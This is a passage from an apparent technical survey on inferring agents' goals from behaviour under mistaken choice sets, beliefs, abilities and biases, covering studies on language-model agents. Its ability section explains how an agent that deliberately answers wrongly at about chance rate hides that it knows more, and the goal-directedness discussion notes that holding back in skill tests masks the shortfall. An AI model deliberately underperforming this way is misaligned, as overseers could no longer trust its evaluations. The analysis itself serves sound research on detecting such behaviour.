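Even if every option on the list was available and the agent knew about all of them, the observer still has to decide how finely to divide them. The earlier example of a pony and two bicycles is one version of what transport researchers call the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* presents it with a traveller who can go by car or by an equally fast bus. If the list separates red buses from blue buses, the car's probability falls from a half to a third, although the traveller's reasons for driving haven't changed.

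In goal inference, splitting an option into near-copies changes how strongly a choice supports a goal, even though the agent and its behaviour stay the same. In the minimal case, with one x and one y, seeing the agent choose x favoured the x goal by 7.4 to 1. If the list has ten near-copies of y instead of one, the ratio rises to 32 to 1. If it has ten near-copies of x and one y, seeing the agent choose any one of the copies favours the x goal by only 1.7 to 1.

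This matters most when the options are paths through space, because a path shifted by a centimetre can count as a new option. To correct for this, *LESS is More* proposes a model called LESS, which divides the exponential weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths surround it. Three nearly identical paths then each have about a third of their usual weight, so together they count as roughly one option. Similarity depends on chosen features of the path, such as its distance from an obstacle.

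The researchers tested this in an online study where people chose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. A separate group of 37 people saw one path on the left and three similar ones on the right, and 41% went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, although it lies between the two and the group was small.

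A model that predicts choices better should also infer goals better. In simulations, LESS recovered the true goal more reliably than the Boltzmann model when agents followed LESS, but did worse when they followed the Boltzmann rule. The correction therefore helps only if people actually group similar options.

The researchers also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug. No program can add up the weights of all the paths such an arm could take, so the list of options was a random sample of paths, and the inferred goal varied with the sample. In a task where participants kept the mug away from a laptop, the goals inferred with LESS were more consistent than those inferred with the Boltzmann model when the researchers used one demonstration at a time and at most 100 sampled paths. With 300 or more paths there was no difference. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann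 model was more consistent. The researchers think this is because a few demonstrations with unusual features dominate the Boltzmann inference, which makes it stable but may also produce high confidence in the wrong goal. The researchers didn't know the participants' true preferences, so they measured only consistency.

### What counts as an option for a language-model agent

The list is easy to write if an agent can give only a few answers. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a Boltzmann-rational model to the moves of gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, in a maze that it read as text. The agent had to answer left, right, up or down, so the sum in the denominator always had four terms. Some of these moves ran into walls, but they belonged on the list because the agent sometimes made them, even when it could correctly report that the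 way was blocked. The fitted model predicted 45% of the agent's moves in new situations, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a correct list does not guarantee a good fit.

An agent that can run commands or write messages has almost unlimited possible actions. The observer could list everything the software permits, every tool the agent's instructions mention, or only the actions the agent weighed before acting. Only the last list fits the assumption that the agent compared the options and preferred one. A language model assigns some probability to almost any text, so in a sense every action is open to it. But we can't tell from a tiny probability whether the model evaluated an action and rejected it or never represented it as a possibility.

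The difference between these lists can be large. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) notes that an agent that knows only that certain tools exist, but not what they do, may overlook plans that combine several of them. *Greedy Is Enough* (2026) assumes that only a few of an agent's available tools matter in a given deployment and describes this as a basic fact about such systems, but it does not count how many tools agents consider.

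Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and deletes old files in five runs, although it has a tool for archiving them. With the values from the minimal case, an observer who lists both tools will put the odds that the agent prefers deletion at 22,000 to 1. If the agent never considered the archive tool, the five runs are no evidence of that preference. The runs probably share the same instructions, so an agent that overlooks the tool in one run is likely to overlook it in the others.

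Near-copies and irrelevant options can also cause trouble with AI systems. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. They started with the right label and its strongest wrong rival, then added a paraphrase of the rival. Under Luce's axiom, the right label's probability should have fallen from 0.656 to about 0.49. It fell only to 0.640, because the paraphrase took nearly all of its share from the rival. Another model, Kev-4B, scores each label separately before turning the scores into probabilities. In that model, the right label's probability fell almost as the axiom predicts. Whether an observer should correct for near-copies therefore depends on how the system compares options.

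Unrelated labels also changed the odds jev gave the right label against its rival. The typical shift grew with the length of the list and reached about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7, at 255 labels. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeats the test on an open model and also finds that the odds change as the list grows. Both studies test systems that classify text, so they do not show how agents choose between plans.

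*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds that language models from four families also become steadily less accurate as the number of answers to choose from rises from 5 to 160. The softmax predicts a decline too, because every additional wrong answer takes some of the probability, so this result alone does not show that the models overlook options.

### Inferring which options the agent considered

Some agents leave a record of the alternatives they compared. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a design in which the agent drafts an action, a separate step proposes a small set of alternatives, and a predictor evaluates the actions it receives. An observer with access to the logs can use this set as the list of options. It shows which alternatives the whole system had, but not what the language model considered while writing its draft.

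Without such a record, the observer has to infer what the agent noticed from its actions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated drivers who plan as if only some of the objects on the road existed. The method searches for the attentional biases that make the observed driving most probable. It worked well for biases about ice and traffic cones, but less well for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers tended to notice them whatever their bias.

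The researchers also tried to use standard IRL to explain the behaviour of a driver who tended to ignore ice. They fitted the inverse temperature, a rate of random moves, the discount factor and a spurious reward for driving on ice. The best fit was noisier than the real behaviour. The fitted model mostly visited one patch of ice, while the driver had visited two about equally often. Poor predictions of behaviour may therefore reveal a spurious goal. But Banerjee and colleagues assume that the driver's real reward is known, apart from any such bonus, so their method does not yet infer goals and attention together.

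That joint problem may have no unique answer. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, study shoppers who overlook some products, and assume that price changes don't affect which ones. They prove that, for a broad class of preferences, these shoppers buy exactly what they would if they considered every product but ranked the overlooked ones below all the others. An observer who sees only purchases, at any set of prices, therefore can't tell whether people dislike a product or never considered it.

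An additional assumption can distinguish options that were rejected from options that were never considered. If a large enough subsidy would persuade almost everyone who considers a product to buy it, the share of people who still don't buy it is roughly the share who never considered it. An observer could try something similar with the disk-cleaning agent by making archiving far more rewarding than deletion. If the agent still deletes the files, it probably isn't considering the archive tool. But if the change draws the agent's attention to the tool, it will alter the choice set that the observer is trying to discover.

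Even complete records of the options can mislead if the options depend on what people want. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, imagines a delivery app with a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria, each the favourite of half the users. The app shows a second, expensive sushi restaurant mainly to sushi lovers, and nobody orders from it. The original sushi restaurant gets 90% of orders when the expensive one is listed and 10% when it is not, so the expensive one seems to make people want sushi, though no user's choice depends on it. Wang proves that rational people with fixed tastes could produce any pattern of choices in this way. If the app also records how often it shows each list, an analyst can work out that half of all users would pick the original sushi restaurant if the expensive one were not listed, and between 45 and 50% would if it were.

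## Modelling what the agent believed and was able to do

Even with the right list of options, an observer can misjudge what the agent expected each option to lead to. The value of an action is

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) × (R + γV(s′))

where T is the transition function, R is the reward for that step and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. If the agent is wrong about how its actions work or what it is able to do, the observer has to replace the real transition function with the probabilities that the agent believes in, both in this sum and in working out V.

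Suppose an agent has a screen with a target on each side, and two buttons that move a cursor left and right. The agent wants the right-hand target but believes that the controls are reversed, so it presses the left button. It plays three rounds and sees the results only at the end, so it can't correct the mistake. β is 2, and the agent values the button it thinks leads to its target 1 unit more than the other.

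| Target the agent wants | Belief about the controls | Probability of one left press | Probability of three left presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Correct | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Left | Reversed | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Right | Correct | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Right | Reversed | 0.88 | 0.68 |

An observer who assumes the agent understands the controls will conclude that it wants the left-hand target. Each press favours that target by exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, and three presses favour it by exp(6), or about 400 to 1. An observer who knows about the agent's false belief gets the same odds in favour of the right-hand target.

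A more cautious observer might give the false belief a probability of 10%. After three presses, the odds then favour the left-hand target by only 8.8 to 1, and they can never exceed 9 to 1, however often the agent presses the button. An agent that wants the left-hand target and understands the controls behaves exactly like one that wants the right-hand target and has them reversed, so the observer can only tell them apart by their prior probabilities. Ignoring a one-in-ten chance of a false belief made the first observer's odds about 46 times too high.

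The general method is to infer goals and beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula that treats every combination of a goal and a history of beliefs as a separate hypothesis. The probability of each action depends on the goal and on what the agent believed just before acting. To make the calculation manageable, the paper then assumes that the agent always knows the true state of its environment, which rules out false beliefs as an explanation for its actions.

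### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

The ambiguity disappears if the observer sometimes knows the goal. If we ask the agent to reach the right-hand target and it keeps pressing left, it probably believes the controls are reversed, and we can use that to interpret its next choice. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm called inverse soft Q-learning.

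The algorithm starts with a person's actions on several tasks whose rewards are known. It searches for one transition function, shared by all the tasks, and a set of action values for each task. The action values have to make the person's actions likely under the softmax. The algorithm also penalises any mismatch between the action values and the transition function under the equation for Q above, using the maximum causal entropy formula for V. It does not fit the transition function to what happened after each action, because the person may have expected something else.

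A single task is not enough to infer the person's beliefs, because a belief that every action leads straight to the target could explain any behaviour. Using several tasks rules this out, since the same beliefs have to explain behaviour towards different targets. The researchers also tried allowing only beliefs in which each button does something that one of the buttons really does.

The grid tests in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* resemble the reversed-controls example. Simulated users moved around a 7-by-7 grid in which any square could be the target, but they confused the four direction buttons with one another. The algorithm recovered their beliefs accurately when the confusion was the same everywhere and enough tasks were available. It did less well when the confusion varied across the grid. In another simulation, a user who believed there was no inertia kept overshooting the target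 when moving a point around, and the algorithm correctly identified that belief.

The researchers then tried to infer what the users with mixed-up buttons wanted. Standard maximum causal entropy IRL, using the real transition function, failed to learn their rewards. The same method learned accurate rewards when it used the users' beliefs, which the new algorithm had recovered from tasks with known goals. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than random but much worse than this two-stage method, so the known goals seem to have been important.

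Real people are harder to test because nobody knows their true beliefs. Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' actions made most sense if they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. The researchers used this estimate to build an assistant. Whenever a player pressed a button, the assistant worked out where the player expected the lander to go and took whichever action would actually bring it closest to that point.

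Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without. With it, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both), and they took 84 actions per minute instead of 18. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Even without help, they rated their understanding of how to complete the task at 6.42 on average, so their crashes did not come from confusion about the goal.

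The researchers take the improvement as evidence that they estimated the players' beliefs correctly. The evidence is indirect, because the assistant also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would probably help anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believed about the physics. The researchers also suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. This distinction matters little for goal inference, since the simpler version predicts their actions either way.

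### What the agent did not know or had forgotten

People can understand how their actions work and still be wrong about the facts. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes the person knew this, the person will seem to have wanted a walk. They also consider someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. This person may believe the drug works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their preferences.

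An observer can also underestimate what an agent knows. A courier who has heard about roadworks will take a detour that looks irrational to an observer who hasn't heard about them. If the courier takes the detour every day, the observer may conclude that the courier dislikes the shorter street.

Forgetting causes similar errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine an algorithm that infers goals from the key presses of a laptop owner who keeps forgetting passwords. The algorithm might conclude that the owner intends to keep resetting them.

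Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model agents that forget but act sensibly on what they remember. A simulated agent starts in the stem of a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm has the reward. At every step, the agent has a fixed probability of losing each of its memories of the object. They trained a separate agent for each value of this probability.

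| Probability of losing a memory at each step | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks at the object once, then goes to the correct arm |
| 0.4 | Looks at the object several times before leaving |
| 0.7 | Leaves, forgets, and goes back to check again |
| 1 | Never visits the room and picks an arm at random |

All four agents want the same reward. If an observer assumes perfect memory, the repeated visits at 0.7 look like either noise or an interest in the room itself, which would be a spurious goal. The agent with no memory can do no better than guess, so it seems not to care which arm it reaches, and its goal is hidden.

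The researchers also inferred the rate of forgetting from behaviour. Their method tracks many guesses about the rate and about what the agent currently remembers, and gives more weight to those that predict the agent's next action. After 100 steps, the average error in the estimated rate was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1, with most of the improvement in the first 20 to 30 steps. However, the researchers gave the method the reward, the maze and the way that memories decay, and the true rate was always one of the eleven values it considered. The results show that a memory limit can be inferred from behaviour when the goal is known, which is easier than inferring both.

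### Overrating and underrating ability

Overestimating an agent's ability has different effects from underestimating it. Suppose an agent answers ten two-choice questions, and an observer considers three possible goals: getting the answers right, getting them wrong, and not caring. With β = 2 and a value gap of 1, an agent that knows the answers gets each question right with probability 0.88 if it wants right answers, 0.12 if it wants wrong ones, and 0.5 if it does not care.

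Suppose an agent wants right answers but has no idea what they are, and gets five right by guessing. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the answers will favour indifference over wanting right answers by 77 to 1. But the score is no evidence about the agent's goal. If the agent cannot tell the answers apart, both have the same expected value to it whatever it wants, so it would behave the same way under all three goals.

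Overrating an agent's ability can also lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. If a courier goes to the post office only because the bakery's gate is too heavy to open, an observer who assumes the courier could open it may conclude that the courier preferred the post office. Agents may also be unable to hold back an action. Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex, and ask whether this shows anything about the pilot's values. A program that labels every movement as a chosen action assumes that it does. Agents can also overrate their own abilities, as in the illusion of control, where people think they influence random events.

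Now suppose the agent knows the answers, deliberately picks wrong ones, and gets one right out of ten. An observer who wrongly assumes the agent is guessing learns nothing about its goal and attributes the failures to a lack of ability. If the observer assumed the correct ability, they would put the odds that the agent wants wrong answers rather than right ones at exp(16), or about 9 million to 1. The low score is a clue that the agent knows more than it seems to, because a guesser gets one or none right only about 1% of the time. If the agent deliberately got half of the answers wrong, its score would look like a guesser's and give no such clue.

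In these examples, an observer who overrates the agent's ability becomes confident of something false, while one who underrates it discards evidence. To avoid both errors, the observer needs some other measure of the agent's ability.

### Measuring a language model's abilities separately

One approach is to test the skills that a task requires one at a time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this to measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that it has been given. Their score is

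goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance)

where achievable performance is the best that an agent with the same skills could do on average. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its skills, even if it does the task badly because those skills are poor. A score of 0 means that it does no better than chance, and a score above 1 means that the researchers have underrated its skills. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, by contrast, does not separate a lack of skill from a lack of interest.

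The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%, so a careful agent would take several and average them. In a separate test, each model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated 10,000 agents that made estimation errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is the achievable performance.

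For example, with four blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best pair makes one of 17. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 but averages only 16.2, its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. Its score would be 0.6 if it were compared with a perfect builder, but that lower score would partly reflect imprecise measurement rather than motivation.

In a second task, the models had to say how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, they also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance at each step that a random action would replace theirs and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia would distract them. The fourth combined all of this with measuring. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times for each task and number of blocks.

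Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores, but no model clearly reached 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, but built a poor tower without doing so. An observer who saw only the final tower might have concluded that the model could not measure accurately.

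The third task shows how a score based on performance alone can mislead. No model did it perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their skills allowed, so they scored very high once ability was taken into account. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building towers to order but no better than the others at the full task.

Long conversations can also make language models less accurate. To test whether this explained the shortfall, the researchers led the Gemini models through the separate steps in one conversation, so that the models had at least as much text to process as in the full task. They generally still did better than on the full task, so length does not explain the whole shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than its skills allowed.

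As with MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a low score does not mean that the model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early may be pursuing that aim, and an observer who considers only the goal in the prompt would treat the early stop as noise. The estimate of ability also comes from behaviour, so if a model held back just as much in the separate tests, its estimated achievable performance would fall along with its actual performance and it could still score 1. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

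### When the agent's world model is unknown

Separate tests can show what an agent is able to do in situations the observer can set up. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent's behaviour in one environment reveals about its choices in another. They assume that the agent maximises its expected utility, that the observer knows its utility function, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. The observer does not know the agent's world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what.

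Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, two of which have blood pressure at a certain level. In the original environment, treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%, so the AI prefers A. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. Under one world model, A would work for 80% of these patients and B for 20%. Under another, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. Both models fit the original data perfectly, because the data don't show how the other three types would respond at that level.

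Across all the world models that fit the data, the AI's expected advantage for treatment A ranges from −0.4 to 0.8. The data narrow this range, which would otherwise be −1 to 1, but do not determine which treatment the AI would choose.

This is also a problem for goal inference. If the AI switches to treatment B for the new patients, it may believe that B now works better and still want them to recover. Or it may believe that A works better and want something other than their recovery. The switch fits both explanations, even though the observer had complete data from the original environment.

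More realistic assumptions make the range wider. If the AI's predictions in the original environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the range becomes −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates good health, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, no choice can be ruled out. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour can never establish whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

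Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range, much as extra tasks helped Reddy and colleagues. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a more encouraging result, an algorithm that recovers an agent's world model with bounded error. The agent must behave very consistently with that model, but need not do so perfectly.

### Information that the agent has but does not use

Asking a language model what it believes, or reading its beliefs from its internal activations, can avoid these problems only if those beliefs guide its actions. In October 2026, Okcu and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, using 3,194 decisions from the maze experiment described earlier. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal.

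The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's position and the state of the key and door from its activations. They took the values of different states from their fitted Boltzmann-rational model. They defined the belief-action gap as the expected value the agent loses by not taking the best action for its estimated belief. Uncertainty about the state causes a second kind of loss. The table compares actions the agent had to give immediately with those it gave after reasoning.

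| Average loss per decision | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty about the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the agent's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. The probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time without reasoning and 13.1% after it, in situations they had not been trained on, so the better fit did not come from more precise beliefs about the maze. The sizes of the losses are less certain, because the researchers fitted separate values for the two conditions and the scale of such values is partly arbitrary. The probes may also miss information that the model stores in another form.

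The researchers also tracked which action the agent preferred as it reasoned, and asked it six factual questions about its situation along the way. The preferred action changed 682 times, but any of the answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good action to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. Most changes in the preferred action therefore did not come from a correction or a new mistake in what the agent could report.

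Other experiments have found similar gaps. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model repeatedly chose between options with unknown payoffs and had to calculate which one was most worth trying next. Its reasoning identified the right option 89% of the time, but its actions often did not follow that reasoning. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), models carried out tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and separately answered factual questions about each situation. Failure to act on known facts was the largest source of error for every strong system tested. Some systems failed to combine the facts, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next step.

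This complicates the correction that worked for the reversed controls. When gpt-oss-20b walks into a wall it has correctly reported, putting its reported belief into the softmax makes the move harder to explain. The observer must either treat the move as noise or infer that the agent wanted to stay where it was. More information would not necessarily help the agent either. JEV, one of the models tested in ALFWorld, read its situation almost perfectly, yet telling it the next sub-goal still raised its score by 16 points, a gain that extra facts could not produce.

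## Allowing for biases that repeat instead of averaging out

An agent that walks into a wall once may have slipped, but one that walks into the same wall every time it passes has a systematic bias, meaning that it repeatedly departs from the best action in the same direction. The Boltzmann-rational model treats each collision as an independent random error, so a long record of behaviour can mislead an observer more than a short one.

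With two options, β at 2 and a value gap of 1, as before, each choice favours one of two goals by about 7.4 to 1. An agent that follows the model picks the worse option 12% of the time, so in 100 choices its 12 mistakes cancel 12 of its correct choices, and the other 76 all favour the true goal. More data corrects for this kind of noise, even if the agent errs more often than the observer assumed. At an error rate of 40%, 20 of the 100 choices would still be left over in favour of the true goal.

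A bias can push the error rate above 50%, which noise alone can't do because an agent that chooses at random is right half the time. If a habit makes the agent pick the worse option 60% of the time, the observer will typically favour the rival goal by 55 to 1 after ten choices and by 3,000 to 1 after twenty.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a general version of this result. If no candidate matches the process behind the data, the posterior concentrates near the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from that process. This divergence is the average amount by which the log-probability of an observation is lower under the candidate than under the true process. In the example, the agent picks the worse option 60% of the time, while the model predicts 12% under the true goal and 88% under the rival. The divergence is 0.65 nats per choice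 for the true goal and 0.25 for the rival, so the log odds in favour of the rival grow by 0.4 nats per choice on average.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) proves a similar result for IRL, in a setting where an observer chooses the environments in which a person demonstrates a task. The loss from acting on the inferred reward has one part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and another that remains however many there are, which is proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. The proof covers only mild errors, where one slightly wrong reward explains the person's behaviour in every environment, and many human biases don't meet that condition.

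### A short-sighted agent

Suppose a courier can take either a reward of 1 that is one step away or a reward of 10 that is five steps away. The courier's discount factor is 0.5, so the near reward is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the far one is worth 0.5⁵ × 10 ≈ 0.31, and the courier takes the near one.

An observer who assumes optimal choice and a discount factor of 0.99 would calculate the discounted value of a far reward R as 0.99⁵ × R and that of the near reward as 0.99. Taking the near reward is then optimal only if R is at most 1/0.99⁴, or about 1.04. The observer therefore underestimates a reward of 10 by a factor of nearly ten.

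More observations can make this worse. If the far reward moves one step closer, its value to the courier rises to 0.5⁴ × 10 = 0.63, and the courier chooses it. Each choice now puts a limit on R.

| Discount factor the observer assumes | From the choice at five steps | From the choice at four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | R is at most 1.04 | R is at least 1.03 |
| 0.5 | R is at most 16 | R is at least 8 |

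The observer with the wrong discount factor gets a much more precise answer than the observer with the right one, and these two choices can't reveal the mistake because the wrong model explains both perfectly. Steinhardt and Evans make this point about machine learning in general, which is good at fitting observed signals but offers less assurance about unobserved quantities.

Allowing for noise does not help. If the courier chooses by the softmax, the near reward leads by 0.19 in the courier's own discounted values. An observer who knows β and sees unlimited choices at five steps, but still assumes a discount factor of 0.99, will infer an R of 0.84 because that value gives the same lead. The far reward now seems worth less than the near one.

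A different kind of test would expose the error. If the near reward is 2 and the far one is three steps away, the courier chooses the far one, because 0.5³ × 10 = 1.25 exceeds 0.5 × 2 = 1. The observer must conclude that R is at least 2.04, which contradicts the earlier limit of 1.04.

### Biases as changes to the planning equation

The courier plans sensibly except for one number. Chan and colleagues describe a range of human biases in this way, by starting with the equation for a perfectly rational planner and changing one part at a time. The equation is the Bellman update,

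V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s′|s,a) × (r + γV(s′))

which a planner repeats until the values of the states stop changing.

| Part of the update | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Take a softmax-weighted average instead | Noisy choice |
| Transition function | Make likely outcomes seem even more likely | Illusion of control |
| Transition function | Give extra weight to good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
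| Reward | Compress large amounts and magnify losses | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
| Sum of reward and future value | Count mainly the highest reward along the way | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting | Lower γ, plan only a few steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues simulated the biased agents because nobody knows the true reward function of a real person. The first tests used 20 random decision processes, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible sizes, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact posterior over these candidates. They scored the posterior by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function, so a lower score is better.

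When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 and the agent had a different bias, the log loss could be higher than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. For example, an observer who spreads belief evenly over 64 candidates gives the true one a probability of 1.6%, for a log loss of 4.2. The loss rises to 6.9 if the observer becomes confident in a wrong candidate and leaves the true one with 0.1%. This misspecification harmed inference far more than the biases did when the observer modelled them correctly.

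In one example of such an error, an agent on a five-by-five grid plans at most four steps ahead, so it walks to the nearer of two rewards because the other is beyond that range. A Boltzmann-rational agent would make the same trip only if the nearer reward were not much smaller than the farther one, so an observer who assumes this model infers that this is the case. Assuming Boltzmann rationality also greatly harmed inference in the driving task described below.

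In many of the random decision processes, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming a low discount factor also worked better than the Boltzmann model for agents that planned only a few steps ahead, as did assuming a short planning horizon for agents with a low discount factor. For the courier, assuming a discount factor of 0.6 would give limits on R of 4.6 and 7.7. Both are too low, but they are much closer to 10 than 1.04 is.

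### When a bias makes the goal easier to infer

Chan and colleagues also compared biased agents with perfectly rational ones, this time with an observer who had the correct model of each. They expected the rational agents to reveal more about their rewards, but after 30 steps, every type of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength that led to better inferences than rationality did. Optimism did best. The comparison used the best strength for each type, and many other strengths made inference worse, so the result does not show that biases generally help.

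A rational agent may behave the same way under several different rewards. In the grid, it detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that plans five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so its path shows which value is correct.

Noise can have the same effect. If option x is better than option y by either 1 or 3 units, a rational agent always picks x, so we can't tell from its choices which difference is correct. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent picks x 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems the reward can be inferred exactly from the full policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent, but not at all from that of a rational agent.

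In the driving task, a simulated driver merges into traffic and has one of four reward functions. The driver repeatedly plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and the observer knows this number. Assigning equal probability to the four reward functions gives a log loss of 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred to true reward | Share of best return when acting on inferred reward |
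|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward function was, so the observer learned almost nothing about it. With a shorter horizon, drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, while the rest merged. The last two columns come from a second inference method, which produces a single reward estimate. Even the poor estimate from the seven-step driver led to fairly good driving, so good performance on the same task is weak evidence that an inferred reward is correct.

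These benefits require a precise model of the bias, which observers of real people rarely have. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but did not test this with real people.

### Giving suspect choices less weight

An observer who suspects a bias but can't describe it might lower β so that each choice counts for less. This slows the inference without changing which option it ranks higher. Suppose people compare a correct answer with a tempting wrong one, and three out of four prefer the wrong one. For any positive β, a Boltzmann-rational model fits these comparisons best when it scores the wrong answer higher by log(3)/β. The difference is 1.1 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1.

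*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tests this on a dataset of questions about 29 cognitive biases. In the training data, simulated votes favored the biased answer over the correct one by three to one on each question. The language model Mistral-7B answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training and about 1.7% of the time after training with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

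The paper's remedy is to set β separately for each comparison. Another language model estimates how likely it is that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, and a higher estimate puts β closer to zero. With three biased votes against one correct vote, the correct answer scores higher if β for each biased vote is less than a third of β for the correct one. This method raised the share of correct answers to 67.6%.

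The method depends on how accurately the judge detects each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it detected at close to chance, the share rose by at most one point. So the judge supplies most of the missing knowledge about the bias, and the method is hard to apply to a bias that nobody has identified.

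*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a related method for demonstrations. It gives each feature of a task its own β, because a person may attend to some features and neglect others. The robot asks for extra demonstrations focused on the neglected features, and treats the new demonstrations as reliable about those features and unreliable about the rest.

### Learning the bias from behaviour

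Choosing the wrong bias model can be as harmful as having none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. The student underestimated how long the task would take, as people often do. An observer who assumes instead that the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that the student loves writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

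The researchers therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network as a planner that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. After the network had learned to imitate a demonstrator, they fixed its weights and adjusted the reward until the predicted policy matched the observed one.

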